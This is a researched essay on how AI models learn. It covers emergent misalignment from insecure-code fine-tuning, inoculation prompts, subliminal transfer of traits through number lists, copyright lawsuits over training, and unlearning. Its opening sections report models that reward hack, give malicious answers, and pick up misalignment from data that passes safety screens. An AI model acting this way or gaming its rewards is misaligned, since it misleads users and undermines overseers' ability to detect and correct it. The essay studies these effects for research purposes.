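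The researchers then trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. A similar instruction that described a model writing code, without mentioning errors, did not reduce the misaligned answers, so the instruction's meaning mattered.

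Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less to change. Russin and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for learning in context. Training pushes up a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request, the push is 0.95. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.80, the push is only 0.20.

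The protection is incomplete. An ordinary instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why. Models trained on the teaching version of the code showed similar weaknesses. In a concurrent study of the technique, Anthropic researchers warn that it is hard to predict which instruction will work and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

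Permission also has to be present while the model is learning to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines models that learned to reward hack, or get a high score by cheating on a task. These models became more misaligned in general, unless the context during training presented the cheating as acceptable. The researchers also tried teaching a model beforehand, through documents, that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers stayed consistent with this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment. The comparison with people is weaker here, because a person who sincerely thought a shortcut was allowed would probably not feel like a cheat for taking it.

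### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), offers a general explanation of these results. It argues that a model learns in pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people and characters who appear in its text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each example in later training shifts the assistant towards the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

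The reasoning works like Bayes' rule. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the assistant is an honest programmer and a 1% chance that it is a saboteur. The honest programmer leaves this kind of flaw, unasked, once in 1,000 times, and the saboteur every second time. After one flawed answer, the probability of a saboteur is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

If the user had asked for the flaw, and either character would have supplied it 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and gradient descent does not do this calculation, but they show how the same code can support different conclusions. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

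The account also covers cases without malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. The account extends to training sets in which every line is harmless. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, the director of Truthful AI, describes a study that trained a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts. The facts all fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his character.

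Models' internal activity provides some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for patterns of activity that became stronger in the misaligned versions. One was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this pattern to a normal model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

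An experiment without any training supports the same conclusion. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers put eight pieces of harmful advice in a model's context. About a third of the model's new answers were misaligned when the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, compared with about 1% when the same advice appeared as documents.

### Two rival explanations

Giordani proposes that the narrow training wears away the model's earlier training in good behaviour and lets older tendencies return. In his tests, the misaligned model and the original pretrained model gave a sentence about killing humans much the same probability, while the aligned model gave it a much lower one. But Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It showed no general misalignment at first, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the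 ordinary version. Losing safety training therefore can't be the full explanation. A broader version of Giordani's idea remains possible, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that patterns linked to helpfulness become weaker in misaligned models, and that strengthening them reduces the misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject explanations based on characters altogether. They measured how close a model's internal activity on 822 test questions was to its activity on the training examples before fine-tuning. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment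 by 52.5% on average. Models that were merely told to be evil showed no such effect.

This is good evidence against a complete change of character, which should show up in every conversation, but weaker evidence against a partial one. People's habits also depend on the setting, and someone may lie at work but not at home. Closeness also doesn't explain why the same code did so little harm when the request mentioned teaching. Domingues and colleagues call the cause unresolved because the explanations rest on different models, data and training methods.

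### A love of cats in a list of numbers

The character account does not obviously explain a second discovery, which Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
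3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect of these numbers, which have no obvious connection to cats, to the starting point that teacher and student share. Suppose that raising one weight makes a model slightly fonder of cats and also makes it write the number 7 slightly more often. A teacher with a higher value of this weight writes more 7s. Training the student to write more 7s raises the same weight, which also makes the student fonder of cats. In an unrelated model, the weights that affect how often it writes 7 may have nothing to do with cats.

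The general argument works in the same way. Let **Δ** be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J***Δ**. If training reduces the square of this difference, one step changes the student's weights by **s** = η*J*ᵀ*J***Δ**, where η is the step size, so

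**s** · **Δ** = η |*J***Δ**|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This is guaranteed only if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, and it applies only to the overall direction of small steps, not to cats in particular.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a small network learns to recognize handwritten digits. It also has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network, with the same starting weights as the first, then learns to copy only those extra outputs on images of pure noise. The second network gains some ability to recognize digits without having seen one.

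In the cat experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the student but was also given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of how training could pass on the instruction's effect. The instruction acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and training on the numbers pushes the student weakly in the same direction.

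### How much depends on the shared start

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats identical starting weights as a requirement, but later evidence contradicts this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small Pythia models. They counted a student as a success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every student in a comparison group trained on number lists from a model without the preference.

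| What teacher and student shared | Successful students | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start therefore makes the effect much stronger in these models but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often each number appeared. The random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in another family of models.

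Subliminal learning is also easy to disrupt. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for wolves reached 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only 12.9% when they left the instruction out. They found no effect when they trained all of a model's weights rather than a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a result that the size of the added set doesn't matter once researchers adjust the rest of the training. The effect is real, but it may not occur for every preference or every pair of models.

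No ordinary human lesson works like this. Children do pick up attitudes that their teachers never state, for example from tone of voice or which pupils get praise, but they notice and interpret these signs, and another adult in the room could notice them too. Copying out a cat lover's list of random numbers would not make anyone fonder of cats. Two people's brains, even those of identical twins, do not match connection by connection, so there is no reason for the small changes that help one person imitate another's numbers to also reproduce the other's tastes.

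### The argument from upbringing

Parents reward the wrong things, contradict themselves and can't see what their children are thinking, yet most children grow up caring about at least some other people. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that AI researchers were neglecting this evidence. People are the only known general intelligences that regularly acquire human values. The genome can't contain a finished concept such as fairness, so each person must develop it from experience and fairly crude inborn rewards. If that works in people, a model may also acquire good values from imperfect training.

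One objection is that evolution shaped people to live in groups, and AI has no such history. The reply is that aeroplanes fly although nobody bred them for flight. Selection explains why people have a mechanism for acquiring values, but engineers who understood that mechanism might be able to build it without repeating the history. So far nobody understands it well enough to copy it, and people disagree about whether model training corresponds to a childhood or to evolution.

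Critics also say that people look well behaved because we judge them by human standards, and that many would harm strangers for a large enough benefit. A model with an average person's values might therefore not be safe if it had much more power than an average person. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions constrain people but do not yet constrain AI systems. Society could build similar constraints for AI, but that would be a case for better enforcement rather than for trusting how the models were trained.

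In the experiments with insecure code, a few thousand flawed examples undid much of a model's good behaviour, which is alarming if all teaching is imperfect. But good behaviour may also spread. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining text made the later assistant behave better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues investigate whether rewarding helpful conduct in realistic situations has broad effects.

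The argument shows that a learner with the right learning mechanisms doesn't need flawless teaching. It applies to models only if they share those mechanisms, and subliminal learning is one sign that their training can work quite differently. The argument is a good reason to study how children acquire values, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of a model.

### Why reading the lessons is not enough

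An inspector can learn much less from reading a model's training data than from reading a school textbook, because she knows roughly how children will understand the textbook. The flawed code had different effects depending on the request that came with it, and the effect of the number lists depended on which model wrote them and which model learned from them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Tan and colleagues' examples of unpopular tastes also suggest this, since they contained nothing harmful for a screen to find.

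Inspecting the data is still worthwhile because it would catch openly bad advice. But an overseer also needs to know which model generated the data and what instructions that model had, because a filter for words about cats will find nothing in a list of numbers. Measurements inside the model can also help. Li and colleagues could partly predict before training which questions would go wrong, and the pattern that Wang and colleagues found sometimes made a problem detectable before it showed in the model's answers.

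A company that fine-tunes a model on code should also test it on subjects absent from the training data, such as money, marriage and medicine. It should ask each question many times, because a model that gives malicious answers 5.9% of the time will pass a single question about 94% of the time. Some of the questions should look like the training examples, because Betley's GPT-4o mini seemed harmless until the researchers asked it to answer in code.

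## Copyright disputes: who answers for what a model has learned

To train a model on a novel, a company first has to copy it, and many authors want a say in that or a fee for it. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, and most of them challenge the training itself. One popular defence relies on the comparison with human learning:

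1. People may learn from books without the copyright owner's permission.
2. Training a model on a book is a way of learning from it.
3. Therefore, a company may train a model on a book without the owner's permission.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise holds for every kind of learner, including a company's software. The premise also leaves out how the learner obtained the book.

Copyright law gives owners control over certain acts, above all making copies, but not over reading. A person who reads a borrowed novel makes no copy of it, while training a neural network involves copying. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup listed the copies that the AI company Anthropic had made: a working copy of each chosen book, a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, and a copy converted into tokens. Anthropic duplicated the books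 so many times that it said even estimating the number was impractical.

In the United States, a company that has copied a work without permission can still plead fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the company took, and the effect on the work's market. The defence is easier to make if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

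### A reader who hopes to write

Alsup accepted most of the argument from human learning in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued over the training of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

The authors argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup replied that authors have no such power over people. Readers may have to pay for a copy, but he found it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread a book, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing. He compared the models to a reader who aspires to be a writer, called the training transformative and ruled that it was fair use.

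Alsup accepted the authors' claim that the models had memorized their books almost word for word, because at that stage he had to read the evidence in the authors' favour. The claim was probably an overestimate, since most of the models that researchers have tested can reproduce little of most books. His ruling relied on Anthropic's filtering of what Claude showed to users, not on the models having forgotten the exact wording, as the teacher in OpenAI's analogy has. The authors did not allege that any user had received their text, and he wrote that if users had, "this would be a different case".

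Alsup also asked whether someone would break the law by memorizing the modern classics and then imitating a blend of their best writing. He answered, "Of course not." He was right about the imitation, because it borrows style rather than text. But if the same person typed the classics out from memory and kept the file, she would have made copies even if nobody else ever saw them. Alsup reasoned that any copies inside the model served a transformative use. That judgement is about the copies' purpose, so it would stand even if models learned nothing like people.

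Alsup also limited the first premise. Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on, and he ruled that this was a separate use and not fair use. An aspiring writer who steals books from a shop can't excuse the theft by pointing to the novel she later wrote. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* reports that the case settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, and that the settlement covered only Anthropic's past liability for the pirated works.

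### Schoolchildren and the market for books

The authors had also warned that Claude would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed that it would, but said that their complaint was no different from complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from competition.

Two days later, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the Northern District of California, called this an "inapt analogy" in his *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He pointed out that one person with a model could produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He expected that readers would still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but that lesser-known Johnson biographies, ordinary romances and spy novels might lose many of their buyers.

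Chhabria objected to settling a question about sales by comparing how people and models learn, though he did not dispute that training is transformative. Society can let children learn from any book partly because each child will grow up to write few books or none. A model's output isn't limited in this way, and in Chhabria's view the conclusion that such learning should be allowed depends on that limit.

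Alsup's position also has some merit. A very prolific novelist who learned the trade from other writers' romances, and then took most of their readers, would owe those writers nothing. Chhabria's approach therefore requires the law to count a kind of harm from models that it ignores when it comes from people. He can reply that no person could take readers on this scale, and that judges have to consider how much harm a use would do as well as what kind. Experiments on memory can't decide between the two judges, but evidence about sales could show how large the harm is.

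The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* brought no such evidence about their own books, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that the ruling bound only them and that they had "made the wrong arguments". He also found that Meta's Llama models could not generate enough of their text to matter. That finding fits the extraction experiments on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But one of those models could reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, so the finding does not apply to every author.

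### Imperfect impressions and perfect copies

A month before these rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* rejected both premises. The Office advises Congress, and its reports don't bind judges. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the report came out a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before it reportedly fired the head of the Office.

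The Office agreed that training a general model on varied data will often be transformative, but not because it resembles learning. Fair use does not cover everything people copy in order to learn, it said. A student could not rely on it to copy every book in a library, and the Office saw no reason to allow a computer more. It also said that human learning and model training differ in ways that matter to copyright. People keep only "imperfect impressions" of what they read, shaped by their personalities and memories, whereas training involves "the creation of perfect copies" and produces a model that can create at superhuman speed and scale.

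| Authority | May people learn freely from books? | Is training enough like learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup, in *Bartz* | Yes, though they may have to pay for the copy | Yes |
| Chhabria, in *Kadrey* | Not in dispute | Not when it comes to effects on the market |
| U.S. Copyright Office | Only from copies they obtained lawfully | No |

The contrast between human impressions and machine copies compares a reader's memory with a model's training files. Those files are perfect copies, but so is the book on the reader's desk. A reader's memory corresponds to the model's weights, and the difference there is smaller. Most readers and most models can recite very little of most books, though some people and some models have memorized a whole one. Models can also alter what they retain, as Spens and Burgess's model did when it added a football match to a folktale.

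Memorization is still a larger problem in models than in people, because a single model can hold long passages from many books and produce them for anyone who asks. But the problem occurs with particular books and particular models, and in that sentence the Office treats it as a property of all training.

This objection doesn't affect the Office's other arguments. The student in the library would be in the wrong even if she remembered the books badly, and a model that retained only the gist could still write faster than any person. The Office quoted Robert Brauneis, a law professor, who argues that copyright owners' rights are defined as they are because lawmakers took human limits for granted.

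### A search engine that wrote nothing

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first US appeal on whether AI training can be fair use, and the AI company lost, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. The start-up Ross built a rival service that answered users' legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are free of copyright.

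*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) explains how Ross's system learned to choose the passages. Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For 2,243 headnotes, the trial judge found the questions so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the original opinions, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

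In September 2026, the court of appeals held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Ross had meant to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross's system was not generative. Its answers contained only the words of judges, so nobody received a headnote from it. A company can therefore lose even when its system outputs none of the copied text. But *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that Ross also differs from the companies behind chatbots because it copied legal summaries of fairly low creativity and competed more directly with their owner. Alsup had already distinguished the trial ruling because Ross's AI was not generative. He thought a better comparison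 would be a system that trained on legal texts and then wrote new ones.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, observed that Ross was bankrupt and its technology a niche product, so lawyers mostly wanted to know what the trial ruling meant for generative AI. They still want to know, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected other AI cases to test the appeal court's reasoning almost at once.

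In late October 2026, Judge Sidney Stein had not yet ruled on the defendants' requests to decide the New York cases against OpenAI without a trial. In a brief opposing those requests, the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, cites the Ross decision and argues that AI companies already pay for training material and that losing such fees is a real harm to owners. Alsup and Chhabria both held that authors have no right to the market for training material. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, the New York plaintiffs also complain about what the models produce. In 2025 Stein declined to dismiss claims that some of OpenAI's outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works.

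### Do the weights contain a copy?

If a model's weights count as a copy of a book, a company may need permission to keep the model or pass it on, whatever the courts decide about training. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions on whether weights can count as a copy.

In Munich, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the models stored them only as numbers that make certain words probable. German law lets companies copy texts to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover a model that retains the lyrics.

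In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing a pirated book. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because an "infringing copy" must at some point have contained a copy, and she found that the model's weights had never stored Getty's photographs.

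The two judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA could show the court ChatGPT reproducing its lyrics. Getty argued that the weights could be an infringing copy even if they stored none of its pictures, because Stability AI had copied the pictures in training. Both judgments make sense if a model can contain one work and not another. However, Smith's description of the weights as purely the product of learned patterns is too general, because researchers had already extracted about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

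Lemley and Cooper say that no US court has yet had to decide this question, though several have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything it was trained on. They predict that US courts will ask how the model functions and treat it as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but not *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy, and they suggest changing the law. Lemley has represented AI companies in the past, including the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

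"Straightforward" is hard to pin down when a model produces its output partly by chance. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of completing a passage exactly. Someone who tries once will almost certainly fail, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting it at least once. If a million people each try once, about 1,000 of them will receive the passage. A court would have to decide whose effort counts, and whether to count effort spent on getting past a filter.

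A functional test would also seem to count anyone who knows a play by heart as a copy, since she can recite the text when asked. No court treats an actor's brain as an infringing copy. She infringes only when she does something with the play, such as performing it in public without a licence. Since her memory can be exact too, the difference between her and a model has more to do with what the law would have to control. A right to control copies in people's heads would be a right to control what they remember. There is no such reason to protect a file of weights, which thousands of strangers can also download.

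### A song that George Harrison did not remember

In 1970 George Harrison released "My Sweet Lord". The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons, sued. Both songs repeat one short musical phrase four times and then repeat a second phrase, and both have the same ornamental note in the same place.

Judge Richard Owen decided the case, *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs*, in 1976. He concluded that Harrison had hit on a combination of notes that felt right because he subconsciously knew it had already worked in another song. Owen did not believe the copying was deliberate, but he held that it was still infringement. An appeal court agreed in 1983.

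People sometimes mistake another person's idea for their own, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people in groups of four take turns naming things in a category, such as musical instruments. Each person then tried to recall their own contributions and to think of new ones. Depending on the task, about 3% to 9% of the answers had come from someone else in the group, although the instructions told people to avoid this. Richard Marsh and colleagues later found that people copied less when the experimenters made them consider where each idea had come from, so people could often have identified the source but did not check.

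Louisa-Jayne Stark, Timothy Perfect and Stephen Newstead asked people for unusual uses of everyday objects, then had them think of ways to improve some of the group's suggestions. A week later, participants were more likely to claim another person's idea as their own if they had improved it.

Copyright doesn't cover single words or rough ideas, so these experiments can't measure how often people infringe it. But they do show that a person can remember material, forget its source, and sincerely offer it as new, which makes Owen's account of Harrison plausible.

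Harrison lost even though he did not intend to copy the passage and did not know where it came from. This undermines a developer's defence that its model, like a person, copied without intent or knowledge of the source. Developers are also better able to check for copying than he was, because nobody could search everything Harrison had heard since 1963, but a developer that keeps its training data can search it for a match.

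The case is also useful to AI companies, because Harrison was liable for the song he released, not for hearing or remembering "He's So Fine".

### Who made the choices

Harrison answered for his own song, but no court can make a language model pay damages, so when a model reproduces a protected text, somebody else has to answer for it. To decide who, it is more useful to ask who could have prevented the copying, because how closely the model's learning resembles a person's doesn't settle the question.

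In most cases the developer answers for what a model has learned. Judge Alsup's account of Anthropic describes a long series of decisions, in which engineers looked through the books, tried different selections and compared the results. They wanted writing that "an editor would approve of". They could delete duplicate books from a training set, which matters because repetition makes memorization much more likely. Anthropic's pirated collections held five copies of *The Herd*, a novel by Andrea Bartz, one of the authors who sued. Developers can also choose training methods that make exact recall less likely, and they can filter the output. Parents, by contrast, control very little of what their child reads over a lifetime and have no control over how well she remembers it.

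Quotations from famous books are all over the web, so a developer can hardly remove every one from the training data. But the developer can test the finished model on the best-known books, while a user usually can't tell that a fluent paragraph came from a novel. The maker of the ginger beer in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* was liable for a similar reason, since the person who drank it could not have inspected the bottle.

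OpenAI argued before the Munich court that users were responsible for what their requests produced. The court disagreed, because the requests were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. A user who spends hours getting around a filter and then publishes the novel the model produces would have a much weaker excuse. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on books it selected has also made choices of its own.

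Safeguards also count in the legal analysis of training. Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters, and the U.S. Copyright Office said that effective restrictions on output can make the training more transformative. But a filter works only while the developer runs the model. When Meta publishes the weights of a Llama model, anyone can download them and run the model without a filter. Every download contains whatever the original had memorized, whereas a person who memorizes a novel can't be copied.

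None of this would change if models learned more like people. A network that forgot wording exactly as a reader does would recite less, so its developer would have less to answer for, but the developer would still have chosen its books. In the Ross case, people did the copying, because the memo writers took the questions from the headnotes. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for that copying.

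### The case for treating readers and models alike

Supporters of equal treatment can base their argument on what copyright leaves free, without claiming that a network works like a brain. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas, methods or general style, so that later writers can build on earlier ones. Most of what a model keeps from most books is unprotected. If companies needed a licence for this material, copyright owners would gain a control over facts and style that they have never had over human readers. When a model does recite a text, courts can apply the rule they already applied to Harrison. People and companies could then both learn from any book they obtained lawfully, and both would be responsible for what they publish.

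This is close to what Alsup decided. It is a much better argument than the one with two premises because it can't be used to excuse piracy or recitation, though there are still some serious objections to it.

One objection to comparing training with human learning is that developers want the expression itself. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that language models learn how authors choose and arrange words, across sentences and whole documents, which it calls the essence of linguistic expression. Judge Alsup accepted that Anthropic had picked the books for their expression but still ruled for the company. Supporters can say that learning how good sentences work is different from keeping the sentences, and that people also read good authors to learn how to write. This answer fails for any book whose sentences the model does keep.

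Another reply is that charging readers for remembering a book would require somebody to monitor what they read and think, while charging a company for copying files on its own servers would not. The need for monitoring is a large part of why Alsup is persuasive when he calls charging readers "unthinkable". Paying for training is a realistic option. Anthropic approached major publishers about licences in 2024 and then let the talks lapse, while another large technology company soon reached a deal with one publisher. At Meta, the head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

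Meta found licensing harder than it had expected. Publishers mostly did not own the rights to license books for AI training, because these belonged to individual authors, and no organization existed to sell them collectively. Anthropic argued that the cost of so many deals would exceed the benefit. Chhabria was unconvinced, writing that if the books are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

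Chhabria's point about the market is the hardest for supporters of equal treatment to answer, because the rule they propose covers only copied passages, not a flood of new books that copy no one. They can accept the flood as ordinary competition, as Alsup did, but then they are relying on a view about what copyright is for rather than on the likeness between a model and a reader.

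## Harry Potter removed: whether a model can be made to forget

If a company should not have trained its model on a novel, it can delete the model and train a new one without the book. Retraining is very expensive, so researchers look for ways to make the finished model behave as if it had never been trained on the text, which they call unlearning. Two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), tried this with the Harry Potter books on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model that had taken 184,000 hours of processor time to pretrain. They reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that about one hour of fine-tuning effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books.

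### New answers to old prompts

Eldan and Russinovich explain why the obvious method, reversing training to lower the probability of every correct token, works badly. If the text is "Hello. My name is Harry", the model may unlearn the phrase "my name is" instead of its knowledge of the books. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", lowering the probability of "Ron" moves "Hermione" to the top. The model needs something else to predict, ideally what a model never trained on the books would predict. The researchers estimated this in four steps.

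1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more inclined to give Harry Potter answers.
2. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books and suggest ordinary replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then recorded what the original model predicted when the text contained the replacements.
3. They lowered the score of any token that the further-trained copy favoured more strongly: new score = original score − 5 × (copy's score − original score). If the copy's score was no higher, they left the token alone.
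4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the books, with the token that now had the highest score as the correct answer.

Suppose "Ron" originally scores 5 and "Tom" scores 4, and the copy gives them 7 and 4. The new score for "Ron" is 5 − 5 × 2 = −5, so the model learns to predict "Tom".

Eldan and Russinovich had the model complete 300 prompts based on the books and scored how much knowledge of the books its answers showed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. Its results on general tests fell only slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on one test of common sense. The researchers found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that other people could look for more.

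### What later tests found

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, soon found more traces of the books, including explicit mentions of Harry Potter in two of the first ten trials. One answer correctly explained that a "muggle" is a non-magical person in the Harry Potter series, but gave the author as Terry Pratchett. These results fit the method, which aimed to break the links between names in the books rather than delete the names.

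Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the model more thoroughly in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. In support of Eldan and Russinovich, they found that the altered model consistently showed less familiarity with the books than the original when it completed passages, even in Spanish and Russian. But it did nearly as well as the original on trivia questions with two possible answers, and better than the original on short-answer questions. Simple classifiers could find the right answers to easy questions equally well from either model's internal activity. After some further training on extracts from the books, the altered model's completions showed almost as much familiarity as the original's. The unlearning had also damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

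*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) also reports that a model retained facts about the books after unlearning appeared to succeed. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) found the same problem in models that had passed the usual tests.

### Suppressing an answer and removing its support

These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly suppressed the answers, making the model less likely to give them, rather than removing everything in the weights that supports them. The clearest case of suppression involved no training. Shostack told GPT-4 to act like a model that had forgotten Harry Potter, and it replied that it could not provide information about the series, although its weights had not changed. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists as "correct unlearning" an answer in which the model blinks innocently, giggles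 nervously and denies having heard of a time-travel device.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it can leave what pretraining added in place. Suppose pretraining added 8 points to the score of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend, and unlearning subtracts 8. The total is zero, as in a model that never trained on the books. But if later training weakens the subtraction, "Ron" comes back, whereas the other model would have to learn the name from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning in much this way, as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

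### Matching a model that never saw the data

Eldan and Russinovich's stated goal offers a better test than whether the model stays silent. If *X* is all the training data and *Y* is the part to forget, then

unlearned model ≈ model trained on *X* without *Y*.

The two should be alike in their answers, in their internal activity and in how quickly they learn *Y* afterwards.

A model can meet this standard and still retain some information about Harry Potter. Without the novels, it would still have been trained on reviews, news stories and encyclopedias that mention him. It could probably identify him as a fictional wizard, and perhaps define "muggle". Shostack's results therefore do not prove that the unlearning failed, but the model's description of Harry Potter as a British actor probably is a failure, because the model lost more than the content of the books. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge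 that their method may remove too much and suggest training the model on the related material again.

These studies didn't include a copy of Llama 2 trained without the books, so we can't tell how many of the trivia questions such a model would have answered correctly. Matching the original model's score is strong evidence that the unlearning changed little on that test, but it doesn't show that all the correct answers came from the novels.

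Researchers who can't afford to train a second model sometimes use unseen data for comparison. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scrub It Out!* when removing passwords, email addresses and other sensitive details from models that write code. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, correctly predicted 41% of the tokens in code it had never seen, so a similar score on a file from its training data doesn't necessarily mean it memorized the file. Their method cut memorization in this model by about 94% while keeping 99% of its general performance. But an average for ordinary code may be too lenient a standard for passwords, since a model that had never seen a random password would predict almost none of it correctly.

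### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

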